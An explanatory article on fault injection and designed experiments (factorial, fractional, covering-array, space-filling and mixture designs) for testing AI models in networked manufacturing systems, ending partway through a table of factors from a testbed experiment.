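# Fault injection and hazard-scenario testing for AI systems in cyber-physical networks

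## What fault injection tests in a networked AI system

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a system, or in a simulation of it, and observing its response. Engineers have applied it to computer hardware since the 1970s, and their reason has changed little. A dependable system can run for years between failures, as Benso and Di Carlo (2011) note in *The Art of Fault Injection*, so engineers studying its behaviour under faults have to cause faults rather than wait for them.

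Engineers now also use fault injection on cyber-physical networks, in which physical equipment, sensors, computers and communication links together monitor or control a physical process. Many of these networks contain AI models that turn sensor readings into predictions or commands. A fault can start in one part of the network and cause damage in another, and an AI model between the two can make the fault hard to trace.

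### A small factory

Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, used a testbed to study how AI systems in manufacturing withstand disruption. In simplified form, it has five machines that print electronic circuits. Six sensors on each machine record two gas flows, the electric current, the nozzle's position along two axes and its vibration. Near the machines are five small computers, called fog nodes. Each runs a neural network that uses a batch's sensor record to predict whether each circuit conforms to specification. A cloud server assigns batches to nodes, collects the predictions and can run the network itself.

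Faults can enter this workshop at three layers. The data layer covers the sensor readings until the model receives them. Faults here include a dead sensor or a new product whose readings are unlike anything in the training data. The computation layer is the model and the processors that run it, where a bit may flip in a stored number or a node may overheat and stop. The communication layer consists of the messages between machines, nodes and cloud, which can arrive late, damaged or not at all.

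Zeng and colleagues divide the system differently, into a data layer, an "AI pipeline" layer for the models, and a "cyber-physical" layer that combines nodes and links. They also use the word "hazard" for the faults they inject, though in its wider sense a hazard is any condition that can lead to failure or harm. Separating nodes from links is useful in practice because a crashed node and a cut cable look the same from the cloud server, which stops receiving data in both cases, but they need different repairs.

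### From fault to failure

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so someone has to decide where the search for causes stops.

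Suppose the vibration sensor on one machine sticks at its last value. The fault is dormant while the machine is idle, because nothing uses the reading. When printing starts, the stuck value enters the batch record, which now contains an error. The network's prediction may depend mostly on current and gas flow, in which case the label is still correct and the system has masked the error. Fresh data may also overwrite the record before the node reads it. But if the error flips the prediction and a defective circuit passes as good, the node's service has failed.

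That failure is a new external fault for the cloud server. Avižienis and colleagues describe spread between components in this way, with one component's failure appearing as an external fault to whichever component receives its service. The number of failures in a test therefore depends on where the tester draws the system boundary. The wrong label is a failure if the boundary is drawn around the node, but if it is drawn around the whole workshop, including a final electrical check that catches the bad circuit, the same event is an error that the workshop masked.

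Masking a fault can also hide a gradual loss of spare capacity, as Avižienis and colleagues warn. If the cloud server moves work away from dead nodes without alerting the operator, the workshop runs normally with one node down and perhaps with three. The operator then learns of the problem only when the last node can no longer keep up.

Spread is also something one can measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pan and colleagues injected errors into three modules of a perception system in a simulator (two that detect objects and one that estimates position) and fitted a model of how errors in one module trigger errors in another. In simplified notation:

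λ_m(t) = λ_m⁰(t) + Σ λ_{m,n}(t), summed over all modules n other than m

Here λ_m(t) is the rate at which module m produces errors at time t. The first term on the right is the rate expected from the module's own history. Each term in the sum is the amount that past errors in another module n add to that rate. If the added terms are close to zero, engineers lose little by testing modules one at a time. If they are large, a module that looks sound when tested alone may perform much worse when connected to the others.

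Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a cut cable, stays until someone repairs it. A transient fault happens once and is gone, but the error it causes can last longer. For example, a particle strike lasts an instant, but the bit it flips in a stored model stays flipped until someone reloads the model. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a loose connector on a vibrating machine.

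Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for a group that combines transient physical faults with design faults that are hard to reproduce. In their usage, an error that keeps recurring is a sign that the fault is *not* intermittent, whereas a technician dealing with a loose connector would take recurrence as a sign that it is.

A fault's duration matters for testing because brief faults are much easier to inject than lasting ones. Benso and Di Carlo explain that an injector can generally imitate a transient bit flip by pausing the system, changing the bit and letting the system continue. To imitate a lasting fault, the injector must hold the faulty state in place while the system tries to overwrite it, and this extra work can disturb a system that has to respond in real time. They suspect that many researchers choose the bit flip because it is convenient, whether or not it resembles the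 real faults.

### The parts of an injection campaign

An injection campaign is a planned set of injection runs and the fault-free runs that serve as their baseline. Engineers still describe campaigns with the FARM scheme, named for its four sets: faults, activations, readouts and measures. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues introduced the scheme in *Fault injection for dependability validation* (1990), and Arlat, Costes and colleagues worked out its statistics in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993).

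Engineers need a fault model for each fault they inject, a rule that specifies what the fault does, where, when and for how long. The workshop has 30 sensors. If each can have three possible faults (stuck, drifting, noisy) and the fault can begin at any second of a six-minute task, there are 3 × 30 × 360 = 32,400 different single-fault runs, which would take 135 days to run one after another. Engineers therefore run only a sample, and they need a plan for choosing it. They need one even more when they combine faults, as in factorial designs, which run every combination of chosen settings.

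Activations are the workload, or what the system is doing when the fault occurs. A campaign with the wrong workload can give falsely reassuring results. Benso and Di Carlo give the example of a program with two branches of about equal size. If the test inputs take only one branch, about half of 1,000 randomly placed faults will have no effect, and a careless analyst will classify them as harmless. The workshop has the same problem. If the cloud server assigns each batch at random to one of five nodes or to itself, and one node is faulty, a given batch has only a one-in-six chance of reaching the faulty node.

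Readouts are the records engineers keep from each run. In the workshop, these would include the predictions, their timing, the load and temperature of each node, and the traffic on each link. Arlat and colleagues reduce such records to yes-or-no statements about whether the fault became active, whether the system signaled an error, and whether it still delivered proper service. Some combinations are hard to interpret. For example, if an active fault triggers no alarm and the service stays correct, the error may have disappeared through a mechanism nobody was recording, or it may still be present but not yet have affected the service.

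The classic measure that engineers compute from the readouts is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault properly, given that the fault has occurred. They estimate it as N(T)/n, where N(T) is the number of runs in which the desired response came within the observation time T, and n is the number of runs. The result depends on whether n includes runs in which the injected fault never became active. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults, of which 400 never become active, and the system detects 540 of the other 600. Coverage is 90% of the active faults and 54% of the injected ones. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them may badly misjudge the system.

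The observation time also affects the results. Detections that come just after recording ends count as misses, so the coverage estimate is too low. A short recording also leaves out late failures, which makes the system look more reliable than it is.

Coverage is also a conditional probability, and Arlat and colleagues stress that it can be used to predict reliability only when combined with the actual rate of faults. The campaign does not provide that rate, which depends on the base rate of each hazard.

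The scheme fits recent AI systems fairly well. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) reports injecting 23 faults into a language-model system with six components and no physical equipment attached. The faults included small added delays and a silent swap of the component that encodes text for search. The researchers ran 100 trials of each fault with and without each protective measure. They recorded how many components the failure reached, how long detection and recovery took, and what share of simultaneous requests were affected.

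These numbers are hard to interpret without a reference run, which uses the same workload and settings but no injected fault. If a node mislabels eight circuits in a hundred while a sensor is stuck, the stuck sensor may have caused all eight errors or none. Where possible, engineers replay the same recorded sensor data in both runs so that the fault is the only difference. A live network never repeats itself exactly, because message timing varies and the cloud server may assign batches differently. Engineers then need several reference runs to learn how much the results vary without a fault.

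Reference runs also save work. If the fault-free record shows that the program writes to a memory cell at a certain moment, that write will erase a transient flip that occurs in the cell just before it. Benso and Di Carlo advise engineers to skip such a run but still count the fault in the final figures, because omitting it would distort the results. The reference run shows how much harm a fault does. Comparing runs with and without a protective measure, as in the language-model campaign, shows whether the protection helps once a fault is present.

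### Where the method came from

Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known bugs in a program to keep programmers alert and to measure how well they found bugs. He took the idea from air defence, where artificial aircraft on the radar screen kept operators awake through long shifts. Harlan Mills at IBM used this practice, called error seeding, to estimate how many real bugs remained. If a team plants 20 bugs and its testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones, they have found three quarters of the planted bugs and presumably three quarters of the real ones, which leaves about ten real bugs.

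The calculation works only if planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. Engineers now call the general issue fault representativeness, meaning how closely injected faults resemble, in kind and frequency, those that occur in operation.

Hardware engineers were meanwhile shorting connections on circuit boards to see what the computer would do. Later they forced signals onto the pins of chips or exposed chips to radiation. In a 1990 study, Arlat and colleagues used MESSALINE, a tool they built to inject faults at the pins, to test a distributed communication system and a railway interlocking system, which keeps trains off conflicting routes. Software injection followed, using a program to corrupt memory or processor registers while the system runs. In Benso and Di Carlo's comparison, physical injection is realistic but expensive, and it reaches few places. Software injection is flexible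 but can only reach what program instructions can access. Simulation can inject faults anywhere, but its results depend on the quality of the model.

### What a learned model changes

Fault injection methods were developed for computers whose output has a definite right answer. If a processor adds two numbers and the sum differs from the reference run, something has gone wrong. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) note that developers write the decision logic of a conventional system into its code, whereas a neural network derives its logic from data. They therefore count an AI service as failing when its behaviour "does not meet the expected outcome". Whether generated text meets the expected outcome can be a matter of judgement.

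Even with the workshop's yes-or-no labels, a fault's effect is hard to measure because the network also makes mistakes when no fault is present. Suppose it labels 93 of 100 circuits correctly in the reference run. With a noisy sensor, five of those 93 labels become wrong and two of the seven wrong labels become right. Accuracy drops by only three percentage points, although seven labels have changed. The number of changed labels measures how much the fault altered the output, while the drop in accuracy measures how much worse the results are for the user.

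Testers also need to know which labels are correct. In a real factory, someone finds out by measuring the circuit once it is finished. Zeng and colleagues avoided the wait by altering the last layer of a trained network to produce five "ground-truth" models, one per machine, and using their outputs as the correct labels. This makes scoring exact, but the score measures agreement with another network.

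Wrong answers from a model also tend to look ordinary, since "conforming" is a valid output whether or not it is true. One of the faults in the Zeng testbed makes a model give the same prediction for every item in a batch, and no single prediction would raise suspicion. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), a framework for industrial devices, describes how a camera with a timing problem drops frames, the model's outputs become unstable, the inspection station rejects good parts and scrap increases. To the operator this looks like a bad model, though the cause is two or three layers down. Maintenance staff must work back from the symptoms to find it, but a tester who has injected the camera fault already knows the cause and can follow its effects through the system, which is much of the method's appeal.

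Dead nodes and links are easier to notice. In the Zeng testbed, they prevent the task from finishing, so the missing result reveals the fault. Wang, Jin and Kang (2025), in *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System*, reanalysed data from that testbed but excluded these faults because any failed node or link stopped the AI system completely. Their analysis therefore covers only the less noticeable faults, which are harder to diagnose but are only part of the risk.

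Most data faults only make the model somewhat worse, so testers must choose a threshold for failure. Zeng and colleagues define failure as performance below a minimum satisfactory level. In one demonstration, they set that level at 0.75 on the F1 score, a scale from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases. By that rule, a fault that lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.76 causes no failure, but one that lowers it to 0.74 does. A count of failures would hide how similar these two faults are, so testers should also report the size of the loss. If the model keeps learning, they should report how the loss changes over time as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes work by Faddi and colleagues on an image classifier that retrains on disturbed images, and whose accuracy can fall and then recover.

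### Accidents and attacks

The disturbances in that last experiment were deliberate attacks on the classifier. Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults, which someone introduces to do harm, from nonmalicious ones such as wear, honest mistakes and poor decisions. Their effects can be hard to tell apart. A link overloaded by hostile traffic may produce much the same readouts as one overloaded on a busy afternoon.

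The test statistics, however, mean different things for accidents and attacks. Accidental faults occur without intent, so a random sample of realistic ones can estimate how the system will usually perform, but an attacker looks for the worst case. If one bit flip in ten thousand would ruin the workshop's model, a campaign of 1,000 random flips has about a 90% chance of missing it. An accident will probably miss it too, but an attacker who knows which bit it is and can reach it will not. Tests against attacks therefore have to specify what the attacker can do. Faddi and colleagues count misclassifications under a stated family of attacks and range of strengths, and their results do not carry over to attacks outside those limits.

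## Choosing combinations of faults: factorial designs and alternatives

Injecting one fault per run shows what each fault does to an otherwise healthy system, but real networks are often already degraded. A system that masks a dead node keeps running with less spare capacity, and another fault may occur before anyone repairs the first. Learned models can also react badly to combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lane-detection model that copes with fog or motion blur alone but fails when an image has both.

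### A worked example with three faults

In the small factory from the earlier example, three faults can each be absent or present: a failed sensor (A), a processor fault in a fog node (B) and packet loss on a link (C). Each fault is a factor with two levels, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. An experiment that runs all eight is a full factorial design. The accuracies below are invented and contain no random noise.

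| Other faults present | No packet loss | Packet loss (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| B only | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Engineers who test one fault at a time measure only four of these accuracies: 0.95 without faults, then 0.90, 0.93 and 0.92. Separately, the faults lower accuracy by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. When all three occur together, accuracy falls to 0.67, well below the 0.85 or so that engineers might expect from adding up the separate losses. If the factory needs an accuracy of at least 0.75, their tests find no failures, although two of the eight combinations fail.

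The full design shows where the trouble lies. The main effect of a fault is the average accuracy of the runs that include it minus the average accuracy of the runs that do not. For the sensor failure:

A = (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.87 + 0.67)/4 − (0.95 + 0.93 + 0.92 + 0.90)/4 = 0.785 − 0.925 = −0.14

The same calculation gives B = 0.80 − 0.91 = −0.11 and C = 0.84 − 0.87 = −0.03.

No two runs in the table actually differ by 0.14 because of the sensor. A dead sensor costs 0.05 when the processor is sound and 0.23 when it is faulty, and the main effect is the average of the two. The interaction between A and B measures how far these costs differ. By the usual convention it is half the difference:

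AB = [−0.23 − (−0.05)]/2 = −0.09

Halving puts interactions on the same scale as main effects. Some authors don't halve and would report −0.18, so readers may want to check which convention a study uses. The other interactions in this example are zero, because packet loss lowers the outcome by 0.03 whatever other faults are present.

A main effect from a balanced design also gives equal weight to runs with and without the other faults. This makes calculation easier but poorly describes a factory in which processor faults are rare. If a node is faulty for one hour in a thousand, independently of the sensors, the average effect of a dead sensor in operation is about 0.05. The main effect of 0.14 would overstate the damage almost threefold.

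### Adding losses or multiplying them

Whether faults appear to interact depends partly on how the tester calculates the combined effect expected if they were independent. The factorial calculation adds the losses from each fault, whereas Arif and colleagues multiply scores. They study changes to a model's inputs, such as blur or brightness, and score each change by the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. If three changes applied separately leave scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and they act independently, the expected score for all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Adding the losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives a total loss of 0.6, and so an expected score of 0.4. A tester who observed 0.504 would report an interaction if they added losses, but not if they multiplied scores.

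In the factory, the choice between adding losses and multiplying accuracies hardly matters. Adding the losses predicts an accuracy of 0.88 for A and B together. Multiplying the two accuracies and dividing by the fault-free accuracy of 0.95 gives 0.90 × 0.93/0.95, which is also about 0.88. The observed accuracy of 0.70 is far below both predictions.

Arif and colleagues propose a chi-squared test to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. The test statistic is the sum, over all combinations, of the squared difference between observed and predicted scores divided by r(1 − r)/N, where r is the predicted score and N the number of inputs. With 100 circuits, the standard error of a predicted 0.88 is about 0.03, so a shortfall of 0.18 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

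If all pairs pass the test, Arif and colleagues suggest that triples are probably independent too, but this is an assumption, because three faults can interact even when no two of them do. When independence fails, they train a second model on results from tests with one or two changes and use it to predict the rest. On four image tasks and one language task, it predicted robustness to three or four simultaneous changes with an aggregate error below 7% and saved 60–80% of the computation. However, the aggregate error is an average over many combinations, so it can hide a disastrous one.

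### How the number of runs grows

A full factorial design with k factors at m levels each requires m^k runs. If the factors have different numbers of levels, the number of runs is the product of those numbers. Ten two-level faults require 1,024 runs, which take a little over four days of continuous testing at six minutes per run. With three levels per fault, the design requires 59,049 runs and about eight months. Running each combination three times triples both the number of runs and the testing time.

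Order can also matter. Arif and colleagues calculate that three input changes with six levels each (counting "none" as a level) make 6³ = 216 combinations. If order matters, as when blurring and then shrinking an image gives a different result from shrinking and then blurring it, there are 916. The same problem arises in network testing when a sensor fault does different damage before an overload than after it.

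Still, full factorials of moderate size are practical. Zeng and colleagues' experiment on the manufacturing testbed had 1,458 scenarios. Where a full design is feasible, it is the best way to estimate effects, and it finds every failure among the combinations of the chosen levels unless random variation hides it.

The 1,024 runs for ten faults yield estimates of 10 main effects, 45 two-way interactions and 968 interactions of three or more faults. Few people want to know about those 968 interactions, and if most of them are negligible, engineers can avoid many runs by running only part of the design.

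### What a fraction of the runs can hide

A fractional factorial is a planned subset of the full design. Suppose the factory's engineers can afford only half of the eight runs, and choose A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. Each fault is present in two runs and absent in two, so the choice looks fair. Their estimate for packet loss is:

C = (0.92 + 0.67)/2 − (0.90 + 0.93)/2 = 0.795 − 0.915 = −0.12

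The full design gave −0.03 for packet loss (C). In these four runs, packet loss is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent, so the calculation for C is identical to the calculation for the AB interaction. The estimate is therefore the sum of the two effects, −0.03 − 0.09 = −0.12. Statisticians call this aliasing or confounding. Repeating the four runs would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two effects.

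The estimates for A (−0.14) and B (−0.11) are correct only because the interactions mixed with them, BC and AC respectively, happen to be zero. An engineer who trusted all three estimates would conclude that packet loss is about as harmful as a processor fault and might spend the budget on better network equipment.

The other four runs (no faults, AB, AC and BC) are no better by themselves. They give an estimated packet-loss effect of 0.885 − 0.825 = +0.06, wrongly suggesting that losing messages improves the predictions, because this estimate is C minus the AB interaction. Combining the two halves separates the effects. The average of −0.12 and +0.06 is −0.03, the true main effect, and half their difference is −0.09, the interaction. Engineers can therefore start with one half and run the other if a result looks odd.

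Fractional designs become safer as the number of factors grows. With five two-level faults, a well-chosen set of 16 of the 32 possible runs mixes each main effect only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. Such a design estimates main effects and two-way interactions well if interactions among three or more faults are small. Testers have to check this assumption in a network that contains learned models, for example by running a few of the omitted combinations and comparing the results with the predictions.

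### Repeating, shuffling and grouping the runs

Real accuracies vary from run to run. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) names replication, randomization and blocking as the most important design principles for collecting data. Each deals with a different kind of unwanted variation.

Replication means running the same combination more than once, independently. If single runs vary with a standard deviation σ, the standard error of an effect in a two-level factorial with N runs is 2σ/√N. If σ is 0.02 in the factory, eight runs give a standard error of 0.014, and the packet-loss effect of −0.03 is only about twice that in magnitude. With four replicates of each combination (32 runs), the standard error falls to 0.007 and the effect is clear.

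Factorial designs also need fewer runs than one-at-a-time testing to estimate the effects of individual faults, because every run contributes to every main effect. To match the precision of the eight-run design, one-at-a-time testing would need four runs each of the fault-free system and of A, B and C alone. That makes 16 runs, twice as many, and they would still provide no information about interactions.

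An unreplicated full factorial leaves no data for estimating σ, because its eight results are all needed to estimate the average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. The engineers therefore cannot tell a real three-way interaction from random variation. They can assume that the three-way interaction is zero and use its estimate as a measure of noise, but then they cannot test for that interaction, which they might have wanted to do. They also cannot tell whether a fault makes the system more erratic without changing its average accuracy.

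Multiple results are easy to mistake for replicates, which need fresh batches, new random seeds or different fault times. If a run labels 100 circuits but one injected fault and one overheated node affected them all, the 100 labels count as one run. Replaying the same data in a deterministic simulator gives the same answer each time, so it cannot be used to estimate σ.

Randomization means shuffling the order of the runs. If engineers do all the sensor-failure runs in the afternoon, when the nodes are warm, the estimated effect of sensor failure (A) will include the effect of heat. Shuffling makes such a pattern unlikely. It works only if one run doesn't affect the next, so engineers have to reload the model and let hot equipment cool between runs.

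Blocking helps when the engineers know about a nuisance in advance. Suppose the eight runs take two days and conditions differ between them. The engineers can use the same split that misled them when they ran only one half, with A, B, C and ABC on Monday and the other four runs on Tuesday. Each fault is then present twice and absent twice on each day, so a uniform drop in accuracy on Tuesday cancels out of all the main effects and two-way interactions. Only the estimate of the three-way interaction is affected, because it is mixed with the difference between the days.

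A factorial design can still mislead if its levels are badly chosen. In *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured processor performance, which depends heavily on the computer's other components and settings. They defined a large set of configurations and checked how often each experimental design recovered the average performance over that set. For the two-level factorial, only 25.10% of the 99% confidence intervals contained the true average. In this design, experimenters pick one low and one high setting for each factor, so the results describe those settings and may be far from the average over all of them. A factorial that ran every setting was accurate but infeasible for a set with billions of configurations.

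Wang and colleagues were arguing for their own method, and a two-level design can still correctly estimate the difference between the two settings it compares. But their result matters for fault testing because an effect estimated at one level of a fault may not hold at another. For example, "packet loss present" might mean that 1% of messages disappear or that 20% do.

### Covering arrays and the search for failures

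Engineers who want to know whether any combination of faults breaks the system, but don't need to know how much each fault contributes, can use a covering array. This is a set of runs in which every combination of levels of any t factors occurs at least once. With t = 2, the method is called pairwise testing.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a small example with three on-off switches. Four runs cover every combination of settings for any two switches: one with all switches off, and one for each pair of switches on with the third off. In the factory, these are the runs with no faults, AB, AC and BC, the same half of the eight possible runs in which packet loss seemed to improve accuracy. These four runs still work well as a search for failures, because they include AB, which scores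 0.70, below the required 0.75.

However, they may not know which combination of faults caused the failure. If they had run the other half, only the run with all three faults would have failed, and the cause could have been any of the three pairs or all three faults together. Kuhn and colleagues describe how to rule out combinations that also occur in successful runs. Many candidates usually remain, and finding the cause can take substantial further testing.

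The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Each run with ten factors tests 120 three-way combinations at once, so 13 runs are enough to cover every three-way combination of ten two-level factors, compared with 1,024 for the full factorial. For 34 such factors, 33 runs are enough, compared with about 17 billion. The number of runs needed to cover all t-way combinations of n factors with v levels each is proportional to v^t log n. Adding factors therefore requires few extra runs, while each increase of one in t multiplies the number of runs by roughly v.

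How large does t need to be? NIST researchers approached the question by reading bug reports and counting how many conditions had to hold for each failure to appear. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, classified 194 bugs in a web browser and 171 in a web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with recalls of medical devices. The 2010 guide collects these figures and others. They show the cumulative percentage of failures that at most the given number of factors could trigger:

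| Factors | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise testing would have missed 3% of the medical-device failures and 38% of the network-security failures. No failure in these studies depended on more than six factors, and Kacker and Kuhn knew of no report of one that did (*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*). NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, therefore describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

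This rule warrants caution because the data include only bugs that somebody found and described, and Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that these may be the easier ones. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. The server data could instead overstate the number of conditions, since bug reports often listed settings that may have had nothing to do with the failure.

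A larger worry is that the rule may not apply to networks that contain learned models. The 2010 guide suggests that the pattern arises because conventional programs branch on a few variables at a time. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved a single variable and 94% at most two. A neural network's output, by contrast, usually depends on many inputs at once, and small disturbances to several of them can together cause a wrong label even if no small group of them would be enough. The NIST figures are therefore not evidence that six is a limit for neural networks.

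In the NASA study, Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for real-time software and other programs that depend on sequences of events. Most cyber-physical networks run software of this kind. A covering array can include "delayed message" and "stuck sensor" in the same run and still miss a failure that occurs only when the sensor sticks during a two-second message delay.

### Space-filling designs and the edge of safe operation

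Many faults, such as packet loss, delay and sensor noise, can take any value from zero upwards. If accuracy is fine at 0% packet loss and unacceptable at 20%, a two-level experiment shows only that the limit lies somewhere in between. To find it, engineers need to spread their runs over the whole range.

A grid uses runs inefficiently. A 5 × 5 grid of packet loss and sensor noise takes 25 runs but tests only five values of each. A Latin hypercube design with 25 runs divides each range into 25 intervals and samples every interval once, so it tests 25 values of each. Some Latin hypercubes are still poor designs, such as one whose points all lie on a diagonal, so that noise and packet loss rise together.

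Engineers can avoid this by also keeping the points apart. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, recommend space-filling designs for AI reliability because the relationship between conditions and results is complicated. They give a criterion for choosing among Latin hypercubes. With every factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one looks for the set of points that minimizes

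( Σ 1/d(xᵢ, xⱼ)^k )^(1/k), summed over all pairs of points

where d is the distance between two points. (Here k is a chosen power, unrelated to the number of factors.) When k is large, the closest pairs dominate the sum. With k = 10, for instance, two points 0.1 apart contribute 10 billion and two points 0.5 apart contribute 1,024, so the search pushes close neighbours away from each other.

Points that are well spread over all factors together can still bunch up when only two or three factors are considered. This matters if most factors turn out to be irrelevant. *Do-AIQ* (2022), which applies designed experiments to algorithms that detect mislabelled data, discusses a variant called MaxPro that is designed to fill the space for every subset of factors.

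After the runs, engineers fit a smooth model to the results and draw the line where predicted accuracy crosses the required minimum. Space-filling designs map such boundaries well. They can also be used to estimate effects, though the estimates then depend on the fitted model. These designs are weaker at finding rare failures. Suppose the system fails only when three particular factors are all in the top fifth of their ranges. That region is 0.2³ = 0.8% of the space, and 100 randomly placed runs would miss it about 45% of the time. Spreading the runs evenly does not remove the problem, which is one reason engineers also use automated searches that choose each new run based on earlier results.

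### Mixture designs and the class-proportion experiment

All the designs so far assume that engineers can set each factor independently, which they cannot do when the factors are proportions of a whole. If a model's training data contain three classes of example, raising the share of one class by ten percentage points lowers the other two by ten points in total. A factorial design would include impossible combinations, such as all three classes at 80%. Mixture designs, which come from problems such as blending ingredients, include only combinations whose shares add up to 100%.

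Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) were early to apply this idea to AI, in *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*. They studied how unequal class shares in the training data affect a classifier, and whether a change in those shares between training and use matters. They used two biological datasets of gene pairs, KEGG and Bone Marrow, each with more than 80,000 examples split equally among three classes.

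Lian and colleagues tested seven mixtures of classes in the training data. In three mixtures one class made up 98% of the data, in another three two classes had 49.5% each, and in the last all classes were equal. No class fell below 1%. The researchers combined the mixtures with a 2 × 2 factorial of algorithm and dataset, which made 28 combinations, and ran each one three times. The algorithms were a convolutional neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

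They did all of this under three test conditions. The classes in the test data had equal shares, the same shares as in the training data, or roughly the reverse, so that classes common in training were rare in testing. This gave 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 results, which Zheng and colleagues have since included in a public repository.

Lian and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For a given class, this is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen member of the class higher than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the AUC over the three classes and also recorded how much it varied between them.

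To analyse the results they fitted an equation, whose core is:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₃x₁x₃ + β₂₃x₂x₃

Here y is the average AUC, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the training shares. Further terms allow for the algorithm and the dataset. The model has no constant because the shares add up to one, so a constant would duplicate them. Each single-share coefficient is the predicted result for training data containing only that class. A positive coefficient on a product of two shares means that a blend of those classes does better than the average of the results for each class alone.

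All the product coefficients for average AUC were positive under all three test conditions, and balanced training data generally gave the best results. Zheng and colleagues report an exception in the equal-shares test, where both algorithms needed extra class 3 examples to reach their maximum on the Bone Marrow data. The share of class 3 had the largest influence on average AUC. The effect of the shares often depended on the algorithm, an interaction that separate tests of shares and algorithms would have missed.

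XGBoost had a higher average AUC than the neural network, by an estimated 0.11 to 0.14 depending on the test condition. But the algorithms received different inputs. The neural network received a full table of numbers for each pair of genes, while XGBoost received only the row totals, the column totals and the sum of the diagonal. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the input format, just as the half fraction mixed packet loss with the interaction of two other faults. More replicates would not have separated these effects. Lian and colleagues would have needed to run the neural network on the totals as well.

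The experiment estimates the effects of class shares and supports rough estimates of performance between the tested mixtures. It leaves large gaps, since no run gave the most common class a share between 49.5% and 98%, a range that includes many realistic factory datasets. Filling those gaps becomes harder as the number of classes grows. *Do-AIQ* notes that the usual ways of constructing mixture designs require too much computation in high dimensions, and Lian and colleagues suggest running experiments with many classes in batches, each focused on mixtures dominated by a few classes.

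## A factorial experiment on a networked manufacturing testbed

The small factory in the earlier examples simplifies a real experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a diagnostic model could identify the faults disturbing a networked AI system, and whether the system could then recover. Training the model required examples of many faults in many combinations, so they ran a full factorial design with seven factors.

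### Ninety-five circuits and five simulated printers

The testbed imitates aerosol jet printing, in which a machine turns ink into a fine mist and sprays it through a nozzle to draw a circuit. The researchers had records of 95 real circuits. Each record contains the six sensor series described earlier and a label of conforming or nonconforming, based on the circuit's measured electrical resistance. The researchers added four invented series that carry almost no information about quality, so every model receives ten inputs.

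The five printers are simulated. To create them, the researchers compared 128 configurations of an AI pipeline that augments the data, puts them on a common scale and classifies them with a neural network. Five variants of the best configuration serve as ground-truth models, which supply the correct labels. The researchers generated new sensor records by distorting the original 95, for example by stretching them in time. For each printer, they then trained pipelines on its records and kept the best three, 15 in all.

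The experiment used six real computers: five fog nodes, such as Raspberry Pis, and a cloud server. In each task, one of them, chosen at random, labeled one batch of circuits from one printer, which took 360 seconds on average.

The testbed has real processor heat, memory use and network traffic, but its printers are similar to one another because their labels come from variants of a single network and their sensor records from the same 95 circuits. Five real printers, each with its own wear and operators, would probably differ more. This similarity matters for the recovery demonstrations below, in which one printer uses data or models from another.

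### Seven factors and 1,458 scenarios

The researchers varied four factors in the data layer, one in the AI pipelines and two in the nodes and links.

| Factor | How the researchers produced the fault | Normal level | Fault levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed sensors | Replaced readings with a constant or a steady rise or fall | 0 of 10 inputs | 1 or 2 inputs |
| Noise | Added random noise to the inputs | Little noise | Much noise |
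| Distribution shift | Mixed in data from a different distribution | None | Low or high |
| Class imbalance | Added conforming circuits to the batch | 40% nonconforming | 25% or 10% |
| Singular pipelines | Forced one prediction for the whole batch and doubled the computing time | 0 of 3 pipelines | 1 or 2 pipelines |
| Failed fog nodes | Disabled nodes | 0 of 5 nodes | 1 or 2 nodes |
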